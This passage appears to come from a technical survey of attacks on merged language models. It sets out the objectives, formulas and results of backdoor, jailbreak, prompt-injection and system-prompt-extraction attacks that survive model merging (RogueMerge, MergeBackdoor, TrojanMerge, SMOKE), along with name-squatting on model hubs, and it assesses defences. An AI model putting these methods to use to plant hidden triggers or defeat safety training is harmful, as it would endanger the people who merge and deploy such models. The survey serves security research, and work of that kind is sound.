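The attack's success rate stayed at 100% as the number of merged components grew from two to six, and it was still high when the malicious component's coefficient was only 0.2. The type of trigger and the length of the target output mattered more. A rare word worked every time as a trigger, a full sentence about 87% of the time, a particular sentence structure 78% and a pair of special characters 54%. Longer target outputs reduced both the success rate and accuracy. Yuan and colleagues attribute this to the components having learned to give very short answers and then stop, so the merged model cut the target off.

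The variety of the shadow data mattered most for keeping the model useful. With one shadow dataset instead of four, the backdoor still succeeded 87% of the time, but accuracy on the hate-speech task dropped from 84.8% to 71.4%.

They also tried tasks with longer answers. They trained a malicious component on GSM8K, a set of school-level maths problems, and merged it with a coding model published by others. The backdoor succeeded on 97.4% of the maths problems and 93.0% of a set of competitive programming problems.

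In the test closest to real use, Yuan and colleagues merged a malicious component based on Llama 3.1 8B with two published maths models, one of them NVIDIA's OpenMath2. The backdoor succeeded 81.2% of the time on the sentence-comparison task and 76.8% of the time on GSM8K. The attack was still serious, but clearly weaker than in merges where the researchers had trained every component themselves.

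Yuan and colleagues tried three defences on the merged model:

- Having another language model paraphrase each prompt often removed the trigger, and reduced success to between 38% and 45%.
- CleanGen compares each token with what a reference model would produce and replaces suspicious ones. It reduced success to 0%, but accuracy on the hate-speech task fell from 84.8% to 56.8%. When the attack made the model give the wrong label instead of an odd word, about 70% of attacks still succeeded.
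- Fine-pruning made no difference to the success rate.

Some of the published numbers look like copying errors. The Model Breadcrumbs success rates for Qwen-7B and Mistral-7B are identical on all three tasks. In another experiment, with two malicious components, the success rates match the accuracy figures from the fine-pruning test digit for digit, so that experiment can't be used as evidence. Neither problem affects the main Llama-3-8B results, but both are reasons to want confirmation from another group.

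### Why a fixed vector fails on longer text

LoBAM and Merge Hijacking both compute a backdoor vector once, without simulating a merge, and rely on the vector's size to keep the backdoor working after a merge. In *RogueMerge*, Zhang and colleagues argue that this method is too crude for a model that writes text.

The difficulty grows with output length. Suppose that merging leaves a 95% chance of producing each token correctly, given that the earlier ones were correct. A ten-token answer is then entirely correct 60% of the time, and a thirty-token answer only 21% of the time.

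A vector that works in one merge may fail in the next. The attacker also has only a limited set of example prompts, and real users will write quite different ones.

RogueMerge treats these as problems to solve during training, and it applies the same method to four attacks:

- A backdoor makes the model include a fixed string in its answer when the trigger appears.
- Prompt injection makes the model more likely to obey an instruction that someone has slipped into its input, in place of the user's own.
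- Jailbreaking makes the model more likely to comply with harmful requests.
- System prompt extraction makes it more likely to reveal the hidden instructions that a developer has given it.

Only the backdoor needs a trigger. Anyone with an existing attack prompt can take advantage of the other three.

### Training against the worst merge

Ideally, the attacker would choose the malicious task vector τ_adv that works best on average over all possible merges and prompts:

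minimise over τ_adv: E[ ℓ(θ_base + λ·τ_adv + ε; x, y) ]

Here x is an attack prompt and y is the output the attacker wants. The loss ℓ is small when the model is likely to produce y. The victim gives the malicious component the coefficient λ, and the benign components contribute ε = Σ λᵢτᵢ. E is the average over all of these unknowns.

The attacker can draw λ from the usual range, but simulating ε is much harder. A language model has billions of weights, and a random vector in that many dimensions is almost perpendicular to any given direction. Adding random noise would therefore barely disturb the attack, and the attacker would learn nothing about surviving real interference.

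Zhang and colleagues replace the average over ε with a worst case:

minimise over τ_adv: E_λ [ max over ‖ε‖ ≤ δ of L(θ_base + λ·τ_adv + ε) ]

L is the average loss on the attacker's examples, ‖ε‖ is the length of the interference, and δ is the maximum length the attacker prepares for. The inner part finds the interference that harms the attack most, and the outer part adjusts τ_adv so that the attack still works.

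In the toy sum used earlier for image classifiers, a backdoor had to overcome a score of −1, so at λ = 0.3 it needed to add more than 3.3. If the benign components could subtract up to another 0.5, it would need to add more than 5, because 0.3 × 5 = 1.5. RogueMerge trains for this harder requirement. It can try to meet it by making the task vector larger or by looking for a region of weights where small changes hardly affect the attack.

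Finding the exact worst case at every training step would take too long, so the method takes a single step towards it:

ε* = δ · g / ‖g‖

The vector g is the gradient of L, the direction in which changing the weights makes the attack fail fastest. Dividing g by its length and multiplying by δ gives a weight change of length δ in that direction.

Real benign task vectors can be much longer than δ. Zhang and colleagues argue that this doesn't matter much, because only the part that lies along the attack's direction can harm the attack, and that part is small. The average cosine similarity they measured with benign task vectors was −0.01 for backdoor vectors and 0.006 for jailbreaking. The argument is weakest when a benign component has learned to do the opposite of what the attacker wants, as a safety component has when the attack is jailbreaking. They accept that interference may then exceed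 δ. They argue by analogy with adversarial training that preparing for the worst case still helps, but they don't prove it.

The experiments support this. Ordinary fine-tuning on the attack examples, followed by merging with task arithmetic, gave a jailbreaking success rate of 4% on prompts like the attacker's own. Adding the worst-case step raised this to 42%, and raised the success rate for system prompt extraction from 10% to 63%. Simulating interference with random noise instead kept system prompt extraction below 30%.

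### Preparing for unfamiliar prompts

A second term in the objective deals with prompts the attacker hasn't seen. Zhang and colleagues use distributionally robust optimisation, which minimises the loss on the worst collection of prompts within a distance ρ of the known ones. They use the Wasserstein distance, which depends on how far the examples in one collection would have to move to match the other.

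Text can't move by a small amount, so the method works with the embeddings of the tokens. The outputs the attacker wants stay fixed. Searching through every nearby collection is not feasible at this scale, and RogueMerge uses an approximation:

J = E[ ℓ(z) ] + ρ · E[ |ℓ(z + ν·d) − ℓ(z)| / ν ]

Here z is a prompt in embedded form together with its desired output, d is the unit vector along which changing the prompt raises the loss fastest, and ν is a small step. The fraction estimates the slope of the loss as the prompt changes in that direction, and ρ is the weight given to that slope. With ρ = 0.1, a prompt with a loss of 0.20 contributes 0.50 if the slope is 3 and 0.25 if the slope is 0.5. Training therefore favours attacks that still work when the wording shifts a little.

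Zhang and colleagues prove that J differs from the true worst-case loss by an amount of order ρ^(1+h) + ρν^h, where h describes how smoothly the slope changes. The approximation is thus good when ρ and ν are small. The proof does not show that real users' prompts lie within such a small neighbourhood, and the experiments suggest that many don't. The second term of J raised jailbreaking success from 42% to 76% on prompts like the attacker's own, but only from 61% to 68% on prompts from other sources.

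The complete objective combines both terms with two that keep the models useful:

minimise over τ_adv: L_task + E_λ [ a·J(θ*) + b·L_util(θ*) ]

θ* is the simulated merged model, θ_base + λ·τ_adv + ε*. L_task is the uploaded component's loss on its advertised task, L_util is the simulated merged model's loss on ordinary prompts, and a and b are weights that the attacker sets.

### RogueMerge compared with a clean merge

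Most of the experiments used Llama-3-8B. The standard merge combined the attacker's component, advertised for instruction following, with three benign ones for maths, several languages and medicine. For jailbreaking, Zhang and colleagues added a fifth component trained for safety, which makes the attack harder. They used six merging methods and more than 170 merged models in total.

They tested two kinds of prompts. In-domain prompts resemble the attacker's training examples, without repeating them. Out-of-domain prompts put the trigger or the injected instruction into other components' tasks, or come from different collections of jailbreaks and system prompts. The main comparison gives these average success rates over task arithmetic, TIES, DELLA and AIM, a method that sets the strength of each change according to the model's internal activity:

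| Attack | Prompts | Clean merge | With RogueMerge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Backdoor | In-domain | 0% | 100% |
| Backdoor | Out-of-domain | 0% | 99.3% |
| Jailbreaking | In-domain | 2% | 77.3% |
| Jailbreaking | Out-of-domain | 27% | 68.3% |
| System prompt extraction | In-domain | 7.8% | 78% |
| System prompt extraction | Out-of-domain | 8% | 78.9% |
| Prompt injection | In-domain | 29.5% | 48.3% |
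| Prompt injection | Out-of-domain | 34.6% | 47.3% |

Each test set had 100 prompts, so differences of a few percentage points mean little, but most of the differences here are far larger. The abstract compares RogueMerge with earlier attacks, reporting improvements from 20% to 100% for backdoors and from 20% to 80% for jailbreaking. The clean merge is a better baseline for judging what a malicious component adds.

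By that standard, the backdoor result is the strongest. Zhang and colleagues tested DARE and Model Breadcrumbs separately, and the backdoor's success rate was at least 96% with each.

In the jailbreaking experiment, the clean merge already complied with 27% of the out-of-domain requests, even with a safety component included, so the attack added about 41 percentage points. In-domain success was 92% with the TIES merging method and 54% with DELLA. Zhang and colleagues attribute the difference to DELLA discarding some of the changes that the attack needs.

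An attacker who wants a system prompt can try more than once. With five attempts, RogueMerge succeeded 87% to 93.5% of the time. Five attempts on the clean merge succeeded 20% to 31.5% of the time, so repeated attempts explain some of RogueMerge's success.

Prompt injection is the weakest of the four. RogueMerge added 19 points in-domain and 13 points out-of-domain, and ordinary fine-tuning achieved more than half of the in-domain gain. Zhang and colleagues attribute the low figures to the limited ability of Llama-3-8B, because an injection only counts as a success if the model carries out the instruction correctly. They cite higher success rates on the more capable Qwen-2.5-7B, at 57% in-domain and 56.5% out-of-domain. But the clean Qwen merge also scored higher than the clean Llama merge, at 34% and 43.5%. With task arithmetic, the out-of-domain gain was 13 points on both models. Greater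 ability seems to have raised the clean merge's score rather than made the malicious component more effective.

The other attacks also worked on Qwen-2.5-7B. Backdoor success was lower than on Llama, at 73% in-domain and 88.7% out-of-domain, compared with 0% in the clean merge. Jailbreak success was higher than on Llama, at 100% in-domain and 79.3% out-of-domain, compared with 1% and 16.3% in the clean merge. System prompt extraction succeeded nearly 100% of the time, compared with 25% and 20% in the clean merge. Zhang and colleagues report similar success on Qwen3 and Granite 3.3-8B but do not give rates for clean merges of those models.

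Checking the model's abilities would not have exposed the attack. The clean merge averaged 121% to 127% of the base model's performance across the merged tasks, and the attacked merges averaged 127% to 134%. Most of this improvement was in instruction following, the task the attacker's component supplied. RogueMerge trains that component to stay useful after merging, which ordinary contributors don't do. Most of the defences Zhang and colleagues tried left much of the attack intact or made the merged model less useful.

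### More components and a different base model

As the number of merged tasks increased to five, the jailbreak success rate over both kinds of prompts fell from 88% to 63.8%. The rate for the clean version of the standard merge works out to about 14% over the same prompts. Zhang and colleagues describe the decline as dilution, but if the malicious component kept its usual coefficient of 0.3, interference is the more likely cause, as it was for BadMerging.

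Giving the benign components more weight had a similar but smaller effect. When their coefficients rose from 0.3 to between 0.4 and 0.5, the success rate fell from 99.3% to 85.5% for backdoor attacks and from 69.8% to 65.8% for jailbreaking.

Zhang and colleagues tested coefficients from 0.25 to 0.4 for the malicious component. They consider values as low as 0.1 unrealistic because the component would then contribute too little of its skill. But a simple average of ten components would use 0.1, and their experiments do not show how RogueMerge would perform in such a merge.

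Another experiment tested the attack when the attacker has the wrong version of the base model. The benign components came from an astronomy model, a version of Llama-3-8B with further pre-training, while the malicious component was optimised for the original Llama-3-8B. Backdoor success fell from 99.3% to 84.3%. Jailbreaking success was 71.5%, compared with 69.8% when the versions matched, a difference too small to matter. The attack can therefore still work when the attacker has a slightly different version of the base model. Since the astronomy model descends directly from Llama-3-8B, the experiment doesn't show whether the attack works on components with unrelated origins.

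One component can also carry two attacks. Zhang and colleagues trained a component by alternating between the backdoor and jailbreaking. In the merged model, the backdoor had a success rate of 99.5% and jailbreaking 65.7%, with no loss of usefulness compared with jailbreaking alone.

### Why the two groups disagree about Merge Hijacking

Zhang and colleagues rebuilt Merge Hijacking to compare it with RogueMerge. Its backdoor worked every time in the uploaded component, but its success rate fell to 0% after merging with each of the four methods in the main comparison, both on the attacker's own task and on the others. The reviewers who accepted *RogueMerge* for the 2027 IEEE Symposium on Security and Privacy concluded that earlier merging attacks "fail on generative LLMs".

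The two groups measured success in almost the same way, by checking whether the output contained a fixed string. Their experiments differed in other respects:

| | Yuan and colleagues | Zhang and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Components in the merge | Usually 3, up to 6 | 4 |
| Typical answer | A word or two | Often several sentences |
| Training examples per component | 500 | 20,000 |
| Datasets used for the backdoor vector | 4 | 1 |
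| Target output | One word | A web address |
| Usual merging coefficient | About 0.33 | 0.3 |
| Backdoor success after merging | 89% to 100% | 0% |

The coefficients are too similar to explain the gap, especially as the original attack still worked well at 0.2. The number of shadow datasets is not enough to explain it either, because success fell only to 87% when Yuan and colleagues used just one. A longer target could have contributed, since success fell in their own tests as the target grew.

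The amount of training may be more important. A component trained on 20,000 examples will usually have moved further from the base model than one trained on 500, so it can interfere more with a backdoor. In the rebuilt version, the attacker also finished with a much longer round of fine-tuning, which may have altered the vector planted earlier. The weaker results on published maths models fit this explanation, because their developers had trained them far more heavily than Yuan and colleagues trained their own components. But neither group varied the amount of training while keeping everything else the same, so this remains a guess.

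Short answers alone cannot explain the disagreement either. In Yuan and colleagues' maths and programming test, the backdoor worked more than 90% of the time on tasks that need long answers, although that merge had only two components.

A third group has since tested the attack with both two and three components. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Merging-conditional Backdoor Unalignment against Large Language Models*, changed the target from a fixed word to harmful answers that fit each request. This is a harder goal, because the model has to write something different every time. They counted an attack as successful if the answer contained none of a list of typical refusal phrases. Success rates (%) were as follows, with the rate for a merge without the malicious component in brackets:

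| Components | Base model | Task arithmetic | TIES | DARE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | Llama-3.1-8B | 93.3 (6.7) | 92.5 (3.3) | 72.5 (5.0) |
| 2 | Gemma-2-9B | 86.7 (0.0) | 89.2 (0.0) | 82.5 (1.7) |
| 3 | Llama-3.1-8B | 6.7 (5.8) | 91.7 (3.3) | 5.0 (5.8) |
| 3 | Gemma-2-9B | 0.8 (0.8) | 91.7 (0.0) | 0.0 (3.3) |

Merge Hijacking worked even for this harder goal when two components were merged. With three, it failed under task arithmetic and DARE, where the attacked merge did no worse than a clean one. It still worked under TIES, probably because TIES does little to dilute large changes.

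These results partly agree with those of both earlier groups. The collapse in attack success under task arithmetic matches Zhang and colleagues' result with four components, but contradicts the 100% success that Yuan and colleagues reported for merges of up to six. The high success with TIES contradicts the 0% that Zhang and colleagues measured for it.

Chen and colleagues also found that, in this form of the attack, the malicious Llama and Gemma components complied with about 60% of harmful requests before merging, even without the trigger, so a basic safety test would have caught them. On a third model, Qwen-3.5-9B, the steps that thin out and enlarge the backdoor vector destroyed the backdoor before merging.

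None of these tests is a neutral replication, because Zhang et al. and Chen et al. each rebuilt Merge Hijacking to compare it with an attack of their own and had little reason to optimize it. Results can also vary a lot when different groups rebuild the same attack, as they did when Yuan et al. and Zhang et al. each rebuilt LoBAM.

The evidence shows that the original Merge Hijacking results don't hold for merges in general, although Yuan and colleagues write that the backdoor passes on when a victim merges the malicious component with any other models. It does not show that the original results were wrong. The attack is most credible for merges of two components, or of lightly trained components that give short answers. The reviewers' verdict is too broad in the other direction, since Chen and colleagues got success rates above 90% for free-form harmful text. Settling the matter would require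 running the original attack in both set-ups and changing the number of components, the amount of training and the target one at a time.

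## Models that are harmless alone and harmful once merged, 2024 to 2026

The malicious components described so far also misbehave before merging, at least when given the right input, so a tester who happened to try that input would catch them. Since 2024, researchers have also built merges that are far less safe than any of their components. Work on the subject began with the simpler case where nobody intends any harm.

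### Safety lost by accident

In *Model Merging and Safety Alignment: One Bad Model Spoils the Bunch*, Hammoud, Michieli and colleagues (2024) tested several popular methods for merging language models and found that the merged models took on unsafe behaviour along with expertise. A specialist model can be unsafe even if nobody intended it to be, because fine-tuning for a subject such as mathematics often weakens a model's tendency to refuse harmful requests. When one component is already unsafe on its own, a safety test of each component would reveal it.

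Their remedy treats safety as one more skill. They generate harmful requests with safe answers, along with examples from the specialist fields, and use both sets to tune the coefficients of a data-based merging method. The tuning favours coefficients that do well on both safety and expertise.

Merging models that are each reasonably safe has mostly produced reasonably safe models. *A Single Suffix to Break Them All* (2026) reports near-zero compliance with harmful requests, averaged over merges of the ten possible pairs of five task-specific models. Chen and colleagues merged a coding model with a safety score of 70.4% and a multilingual model with a score of 84.2%, both derived from Llama 3.1 8B. The merged model scored 73.8%.

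Some safety behaviors survive merging better than others. In *Asymmetric Collapse in Model Merging*, Choudhary, Rocha and colleagues (2026) merged two small Gemma models, one trained to refuse jailbreak prompts and the other to judge how harmful a request is. The merged models still refused 81% to 85% of the jailbreak prompts but judged harmfulness less accurately.

Merging can also restore safety. *Safeguard Fine-Tuned LLMs Through Pre- and Post-Tuning Model Merging* (2025) merges a fine-tuned model with the version from before fine-tuning to recover some of the safety it lost. *Combining Domain and Alignment Vectors Provides Better Knowledge-Safety Trade-offs in LLMs* (2025) makes medical and financial models safer by adding the weight changes from safety training. Mixing in a base model without safety training reduces safety. In *Navigating the Alignment-Calibration Trade-off* (2025),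 scores on a test of toxic text fell to about the base model's level and stayed there. The paper concludes that a merge of the two is "inherently at least as safe as the base model alone".

These results suggest, as a rule of thumb, that merging roughly averages the safety of the components. But this is not mathematically guaranteed, and three attacks are designed to make safe components produce an unsafe merge.

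### MergeBackdoor: hiding a backdoor until the merge

Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025) presented the first of these attacks, MergeBackdoor, in *From Purity to Peril* at the USENIX Security conference. In their slides, they compare the familiar danger, one bad component, to sewage in beer. They were looking for an attack in which harmless models become harmful when combined, more like Mentos reacting with Coke.

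The attacker trains two components side by side and, throughout training, keeps a practice merge of them (a "shadow merge"). The training has opposite goals for the components and the merge:

minimise over θ₁, θ₂: Σ L(θᵢ; clean and triggered inputs → correct answers) + L(θ_merged; clean inputs → correct answers) + L(θ_merged; triggered inputs → attacker's answer)

The attacker trains the components so that the trigger has no effect on any of them alone but works once they are merged. After each batch of examples, the attacker adds up the corrections for both goals, updates the components and rebuilds the practice merge.

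A merged model can contain a behaviour that neither component has, because a neural network passes its input through one layer after another, which in effect multiplies the layers' weights together. Suppose a backdoor's strength is a × b, where a is a weight in one layer and b is a weight in a later one. If (a, b) is (2, 0) in one component and (0, 2) in the other, the strength is zero in both. Averaging the weights gives (1, 1), so the merged model's backdoor has a strength of 1. If the strength were a linear function of the weights, the merged model's strength would be the average of the components' strengths, which is zero.

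This toy version leaves out nearly everything about a real network, but it shows why the attack is possible. Cross-task linearity is only an approximation, and MergeBackdoor's training has to find weights for which the approximation fails on triggered inputs. The attack in *Low Rank Comes with Low Security* (Dong, Xu and colleagues, 2026) exploits a matrix product more directly. In some federated systems, participants submit the two matrices of a LoRA adapter separately, and nobody checks the product that changes the model.

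Wang and colleagues tested MergeBackdoor on ViT for images, BERT for text, and two language models, Llama 2 7B Chat and Mistral-7B. They used six image datasets, including handwritten digits, traffic signs and satellite pictures, and six text datasets, including film reviews and banking queries. Before merging, the attack success rate was at the level of random guessing in every case. After merging, it was close to 100%. On a task with ten equally common classes, a model that ignores the trigger still outputs the attacker's class about 10% of the time.

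The backdoor survived simple averaging, task arithmetic, TIES and DARE, as long as the settings left the merged model working normally. It also survived when Wang and colleagues added clean components to the merge. Accuracy on clean inputs was comparable to that of ordinary models before and after merging. Even the best-informed detectors they tried could not reliably find anything in the separate components. In the notes accompanying their code, Wang and colleagues recommend checking the safety of the merged model as the defence.

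All twelve datasets are for classification, even those used with the language models, so the experiments do not show whether two harmless components can combine into a model that writes harmful text.

### TrojanMerge: splitting a harmful change in two

In April 2026, *When Safe Models Merge into Danger* presented an attack called TrojanMerge. It is designed to make the merged model comply with harmful requests in general, without a trigger, while each component model still refuses them.

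Every layer of these language models contains a large matrix, U, that expands the layer's input for further processing. The attacker first estimates which part of the matrix is responsible for refusals, by comparing how the model responds to safe and unsafe prompts. This part is ΔW, and subtracting it from U makes the model comply. The attacker then subtracts a different matrix, ΔUᵢ, from each of the n components, under one strict condition:

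Σ ΔUᵢ = n·ΔW

When the victim averages the components, the subtractions add up to ΔW exactly:

(1/n) Σ (Uᵢ − ΔUᵢ) = Ū − ΔW

Here Ū is the average of the original matrices. With two components, the condition means the attacker's changes always have the form ΔU₁ = ΔW + R and ΔU₂ = ΔW − R, for some matrix R. Each component therefore contains all of ΔW rather than half of it, hidden by a term (R or −R) that cancels when the two are merged.

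Suppose one entry of ΔW is 0.2 and the attacker disguises it by adding R = 0.5 in one component and subtracting it in the other, which gives 0.7 and −0.3. Their average is (0.7 − 0.3)/2 = 0.2, the full harmful change. If the victim adds a benign component whose entry is 0, with equal weight, the result is (0.7 − 0.3 + 0)/3 ≈ 0.13, or two thirds of ΔW. With two such components, the result is half of ΔW. The disguises still cancel as long as the attacker's two components have equal weight. If their weights are x and 1 − x, (2x − 1)·R remains.

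The disguise also has two softer conditions. To keep each component safe, the change should affect only the length of the layer's output on harmful prompts, not its direction. To preserve ability, the change should be perpendicular to what remains of the matrix when both are written as lists of numbers.

These aims conflict, so the attacker has to compromise. Components from the same base model have similar matrices. If both kept the original direction on harmful prompts, their average would largely keep it too, and by the method's reasoning the merged model should still refuse. In the experiments, pursuing only safety ruined the components' abilities, while the attack was not concealed when ability was the only goal.

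### How well the components stay hidden

The experiments covered pairs of components from the Llama 2, Llama 3 and Mistral families. The percentages of harmful answers to AdvBench, a set of 520 harmful requests, were:

| | Llama 2 | Llama 3 | Mistral |
|---|---|---|---|
| Component 1, original | 3.1 | 1.0 | 25.0 |
| Component 1, altered | 26.3 | 23.3 | 23.1 |
| Component 2, original | 8.1 | 1.9 | 21.9 |
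| Component 2, altered | 29.0 | 3.1 | 26.2 |
| Merge of the originals | 1.9 | 3.1 | 24.0 |
| Merge of the altered components | 71.9 | 81.0 | 85.4 |

The merged models were clearly unsafe, giving harmful answers to between 72% and 85% of requests, but the evidence that their components were safe is much weaker. *When Safe Models Merge into Danger* describes the components' safety as comparable to that of the originals, citing Mistral. On Llama 2, however, the rate of harmful answers rose from 3.1% to 26.3% for the first component and from 8.1% to 29.0% for the second, and on Llama 3 it rose from 1.0% to 23.3% for the first. A standard safety test comparing these components with the originals would show that they had become less safe.

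The Mistral components keep safety scores similar to those of the originals, but the originals already gave harmful answers about a quarter of the time. These components also lost the most ability, with accuracy on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, falling from 64.1% to 48.1% and 49.7%. Only one of the six components, the second from Llama 3, stayed close to its original on safety without a very large loss of accuracy, and its accuracy still fell from 65.0% to 59.7%.

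The paper's introduction describes an increase in harmful answers from 1.9% to 85.4%, but those figures come from different model families. The 1.9% is from Llama 2 and the 85.4% is from Mistral, whose clean merge already gave harmful answers 24.0% of the time. The largest rise within one family was on Llama 3, from 3.1% to 81.0%.

Unless stated otherwise, the researchers tried combinations of merging settings and reported the one that produced the most harm. The results give a fair idea of the worst case but probably overstate the harm an ordinary user would see, since that user would choose settings that make the model useful. With the most harmful settings, the attack scored between 60.6% and 88.1% across task arithmetic, DARE, TIES and KnOTS, which aligns the components' changes before merging them.

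The tests of individual settings are more informative. When the researchers scaled the whole combined change by a factor λ, the attack was weak at 0.4 or below (20% on Llama 3), became much stronger near 0.6 and peaked at 1. By the arithmetic above, adding one honest component leaves 0.67 of ΔW and adding two leaves 0.5, so the attack might still work with one but weaken with two. This is only an estimate, because the study tested only two-component merges and honest components could interfere in other ways.

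Unequal merging weights also weaken the attack, as expected when some of R is left over. On Mistral, the harmful score fell from 84.8% with weights of 0.6 and 0.4 to 46.9% with weights of 0.9 and 0.1. Using DARE to drop 80% of the changes cut the Llama 3 score to 14.2%, while the Mistral score stayed above 63% at every drop rate.

The study also tested Hammoud and colleagues' remedy, a search that gave nearly all the weight to one model and almost none to the other. The researchers count this as a failure of the defence, and it did fail to produce a useful merge. But it also avoided the harmful combination, and such lopsided weights would give a user good reason to look more closely.

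### Would anyone merge both components?

In their basic form, MergeBackdoor and TrojanMerge work only if the victim chooses two components from the same attacker, whereas single-component attacks such as BadMerging need only one. Chen and colleagues write that controlling all the components "may be less realistic in practice".

Adapters chosen at random would almost never satisfy the condition. If someone picks three at random from the 958 usable adapters that researchers found for Llama 3.1 8B-Instruct, the chance of including one particular adapter is about 1 in 320. The chance of including two particular adapters is about 1 in 153,000.

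People don't choose models to merge at random, and an attacker can encourage a particular merge by publishing the two components as a set. A coding model and a mathematics model from one account, with the same base and format, are a natural pair because so many adapters on the hub are incompatible. Promptfoo, which makes tools for testing language models, describes a similar attack called Colluding LoRA, in which two adapters each refuse harmful requests but comply when combined. It points out that the attacker could recommend using them together in their descriptions on the hub. The attacker could also upload a finished merge with its recipe for others to copy and adapt.

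A victim who follows such a recommendation merges exactly two components, probably with equal weights, and TrojanMerge works best under those conditions. Someone who merges components from many independent publishers is nearly safe from it. There is no public count of how often people merge two components from one source, so any estimate of the overall risk would be a guess.

### SMOKE: one component is enough

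In October 2026, Chen and colleagues introduced SMOKE, an attack that doesn't need a second component. It produces a single model that refuses harmful requests with or without the trigger. After the victim merges it with benign models, the merged model still usually refuses harmful requests without the trigger but complies when the trigger is present.

The attacker doesn't know the other components, so the training alternates between two steps. One step searches for a change to the weights, ν, that makes the hidden backdoor as hard as possible to activate. The other adjusts the component so that it stays safe alone and the backdoor still works after adding ν:

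minimise over θ_adv: L_safe(θ_adv) + L_safe(θ_adv + ν; no trigger) + L_harm(θ_adv + ν; trigger)

RogueMerge also trains against a worst case, but it does not require the component to behave well on the attacker's prompts before merging. SMOKE's search limits ν to low-rank changes, like those of a LoRA adapter. Training failed altogether without that limit, and the backdoor's success rate never exceeded 12.5% without the worst-case search.

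On Llama 3.1, Gemma 2 and Qwen 3.5 models, the malicious component alone complied with none of the 120 test requests, with or without the trigger. Merges of two or three components complied with 86% to 96% of requests when the trigger was present, as measured by a test that looks for refusal phrases. The rate was 72% to 86% on a stricter test, in which GPT-5.4 judged whether each answer was harmful. Even without the trigger, some Gemma merges gave harmful answers to about a third of requests, according to the same judge.

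The standard tests used a merging coefficient of 1, which is high. With two Qwen components, the attack worked at least 91.7% of the time for coefficients between 0.4 and 1.4. Simple averaging was a different matter:

| Components averaged | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Success with trigger (%) | 91.7 | 87.5 | 16.7 | 4.2 | 0 | 0 |

So averaging four or more models mostly defeats this version of the attack, through the same dilution that weakens ordinary backdoors. The experiments don't test the conventional coefficient of 0.3, which lies between the values where the attack succeeded and those where it failed. Chen and colleagues suggest that enlarging the relevant weights could help the attack at low coefficients, but they did not test this.

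They also prove that if merging moves the weights by at most a distance ρ, such a component must lie within ρ of the edge of the region where the model is safe. Otherwise the merge could not push it out. The component's safety is therefore fragile, and changes other than merging can sometimes expose it. Compressing the Llama component to 8-bit numbers made it comply with 72.5% of harmful requests without the trigger and 91.7% with it, but a short round of fine-tuning on instructions left it almost unchanged.

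### Why testing the components is not enough

The same geometry explains why testing each component for safety can't certify the merged model. Each possible setting of the weights is a point, and the safe models form a region. The average of two models is the midpoint between them, so averaging two safe models always gives a safe one only if the region contains the midpoint of every pair of its points. A region with a dent or a hole does not. MergeBackdoor shows that such gaps exist for classification and that an attacker can find them. SMOKE shows the same for harmful text.

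Task arithmetic is even less predictable because the coefficients need not add up to 1, so the merged model can lie well outside the space between its components. When Chen and colleagues merged seven Qwen models with a coefficient of 1 for each, the result complied with 92.5% of harmful requests without any trigger, although none of the seven had exceeded 4.2% alone. One of the seven was the SMOKE component, and they made no comparison without it, so it is unclear whether that component caused the increase. They suspect interference between the models' safety training. With five models or fewer, compliance without the trigger was zero.

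*Adversaries Can Misuse Combinations of Safe Models* (2025) makes a similar argument about models that are not merged. An attacker can split a malicious task into parts, giving the difficult but harmless ones to a capable model that refuses malicious requests and the easy but malicious ones to a weaker model that complies. Testing either model alone would miss what the two can do together.

A hub could not solve the problem by testing combinations in advance. The 958 Llama adapters alone make 458,403 pairs, and people can merge each pair by several methods and with any coefficients. Only the person making the merge knows which combination to test, and changing the coefficients requires a new test.

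Testing the merged model should catch TrojanMerge, which needs no trigger and leaves the model complying with most harmful requests. Testing works less well against a triggered backdoor, because the tester doesn't know the trigger. BEAT, a scanner that inspects prompts as they arrive, separated triggered from ordinary harmful prompts in SMOKE's merged models with an AUC of 94% to 100%, compared with 50% to 57% for the components alone. A developer relying on an ordinary safety test, however, would have kept the malicious component that Chen and colleagues present as a safety specialist. Adding it to a merge of coding and multilingual models raised the safety score from 73.8% to 83.3%.

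## How malicious components are made attractive to download and merge

Most experiments so far begin after the victim has picked the malicious component, so they don't address the objection that users have little reason to download a stranger's model when established developers offer tested ones. In *LoRATK*, Liu, Zhong and colleagues (2025) call this one of the most common practical criticisms of backdoor research and write that earlier attacks on language models generally gave users no clear reason to download the malicious model. An attacker can provide a reason by posing as an established developer or by offering something that established developers don't.

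### Borrowing a trusted name

In 2023, two employees of the company Mithril Security posed as an established developer. Huynh and Hardouin, in *PoisonGPT*, describe how they took GPT-J-6B, an open model from the research group EleutherAI, and changed one fact in it, so that the model named Yuri Gagarin as the first man on the moon. They used ROME, a method that edits a fact by adding a small change to one weight matrix:

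W′ = W + u·vᵀ

The change is a column of numbers, u, multiplied by a row, vᵀ, so it has the same form as a rank-1 LoRA adapter. The model was then uploaded to Hugging Face under the name "EleuterAI", a misspelling of EleutherAI.

On ToxiGen, a test about toxic statements, the edited model's accuracy differed from the original's by 0.1%. This suggests that the edit did not change other behaviour, but a toxicity test would not be expected to detect a false claim about the moon.

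PoisonGPT is weak evidence that people would fall for the trick. Huynh and Hardouin give no download figures, and they concede that the false name works only if the user makes a mistake. According to a press account in the AI Incident Database, the fake page carried a warning that it did not belong to the real EleutherAI, though with no mention of the tampering. PoisonGPT's weight-editing method is also dated. Li, Liu and colleagues (2026) found in *Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models* that weight-editing attacks that had succeeded on earlier models had less effect on modern open ones.

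The naming trick has remained in use since the demonstration. *ConfuGuard* (Jiang, Çakar et al., 2025) calls it impersonation squatting and gives the example of an account named "facebook-llama" that offered a model from Meta's real account, "meta-llama". The paper also examines 240 malicious packages with misleading names on NPM, a registry of JavaScript software. In 32 of them (13.3%), the attacker added the malware five days or more after the release, possibly to gain users first. A model's owner can also replace its files after release, so a component that passed a check may later have different weights.

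Some naming attacks work even when the user reads the name correctly. Unit 42, the research group of the security company Palo Alto Networks, describes how an attacker can register the name of a deleted Hugging Face account and recreate its models under their old paths. Any program that fetches one of those models by its old path then gets the attacker's version. Checkmarx's *AI Model Confusion* describes a related problem with programs that load a model from a local folder. If the folder is missing, the loading software may look for a Hugging Face account with the folder's name. Checkmarx found this weakness in sample code from large companies, though it found no malicious use, and registered several of the names to keep attackers from using them.

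Merging looks especially exposed to name reuse, because a merge recipe lists its components by name. If the author of one component deletes their account and an attacker takes over the account name, anyone who reruns an old recipe could merge in the attacker's weights, even though the recipe hasn't changed.

### LoRATK: one backdoor for many useful adapters

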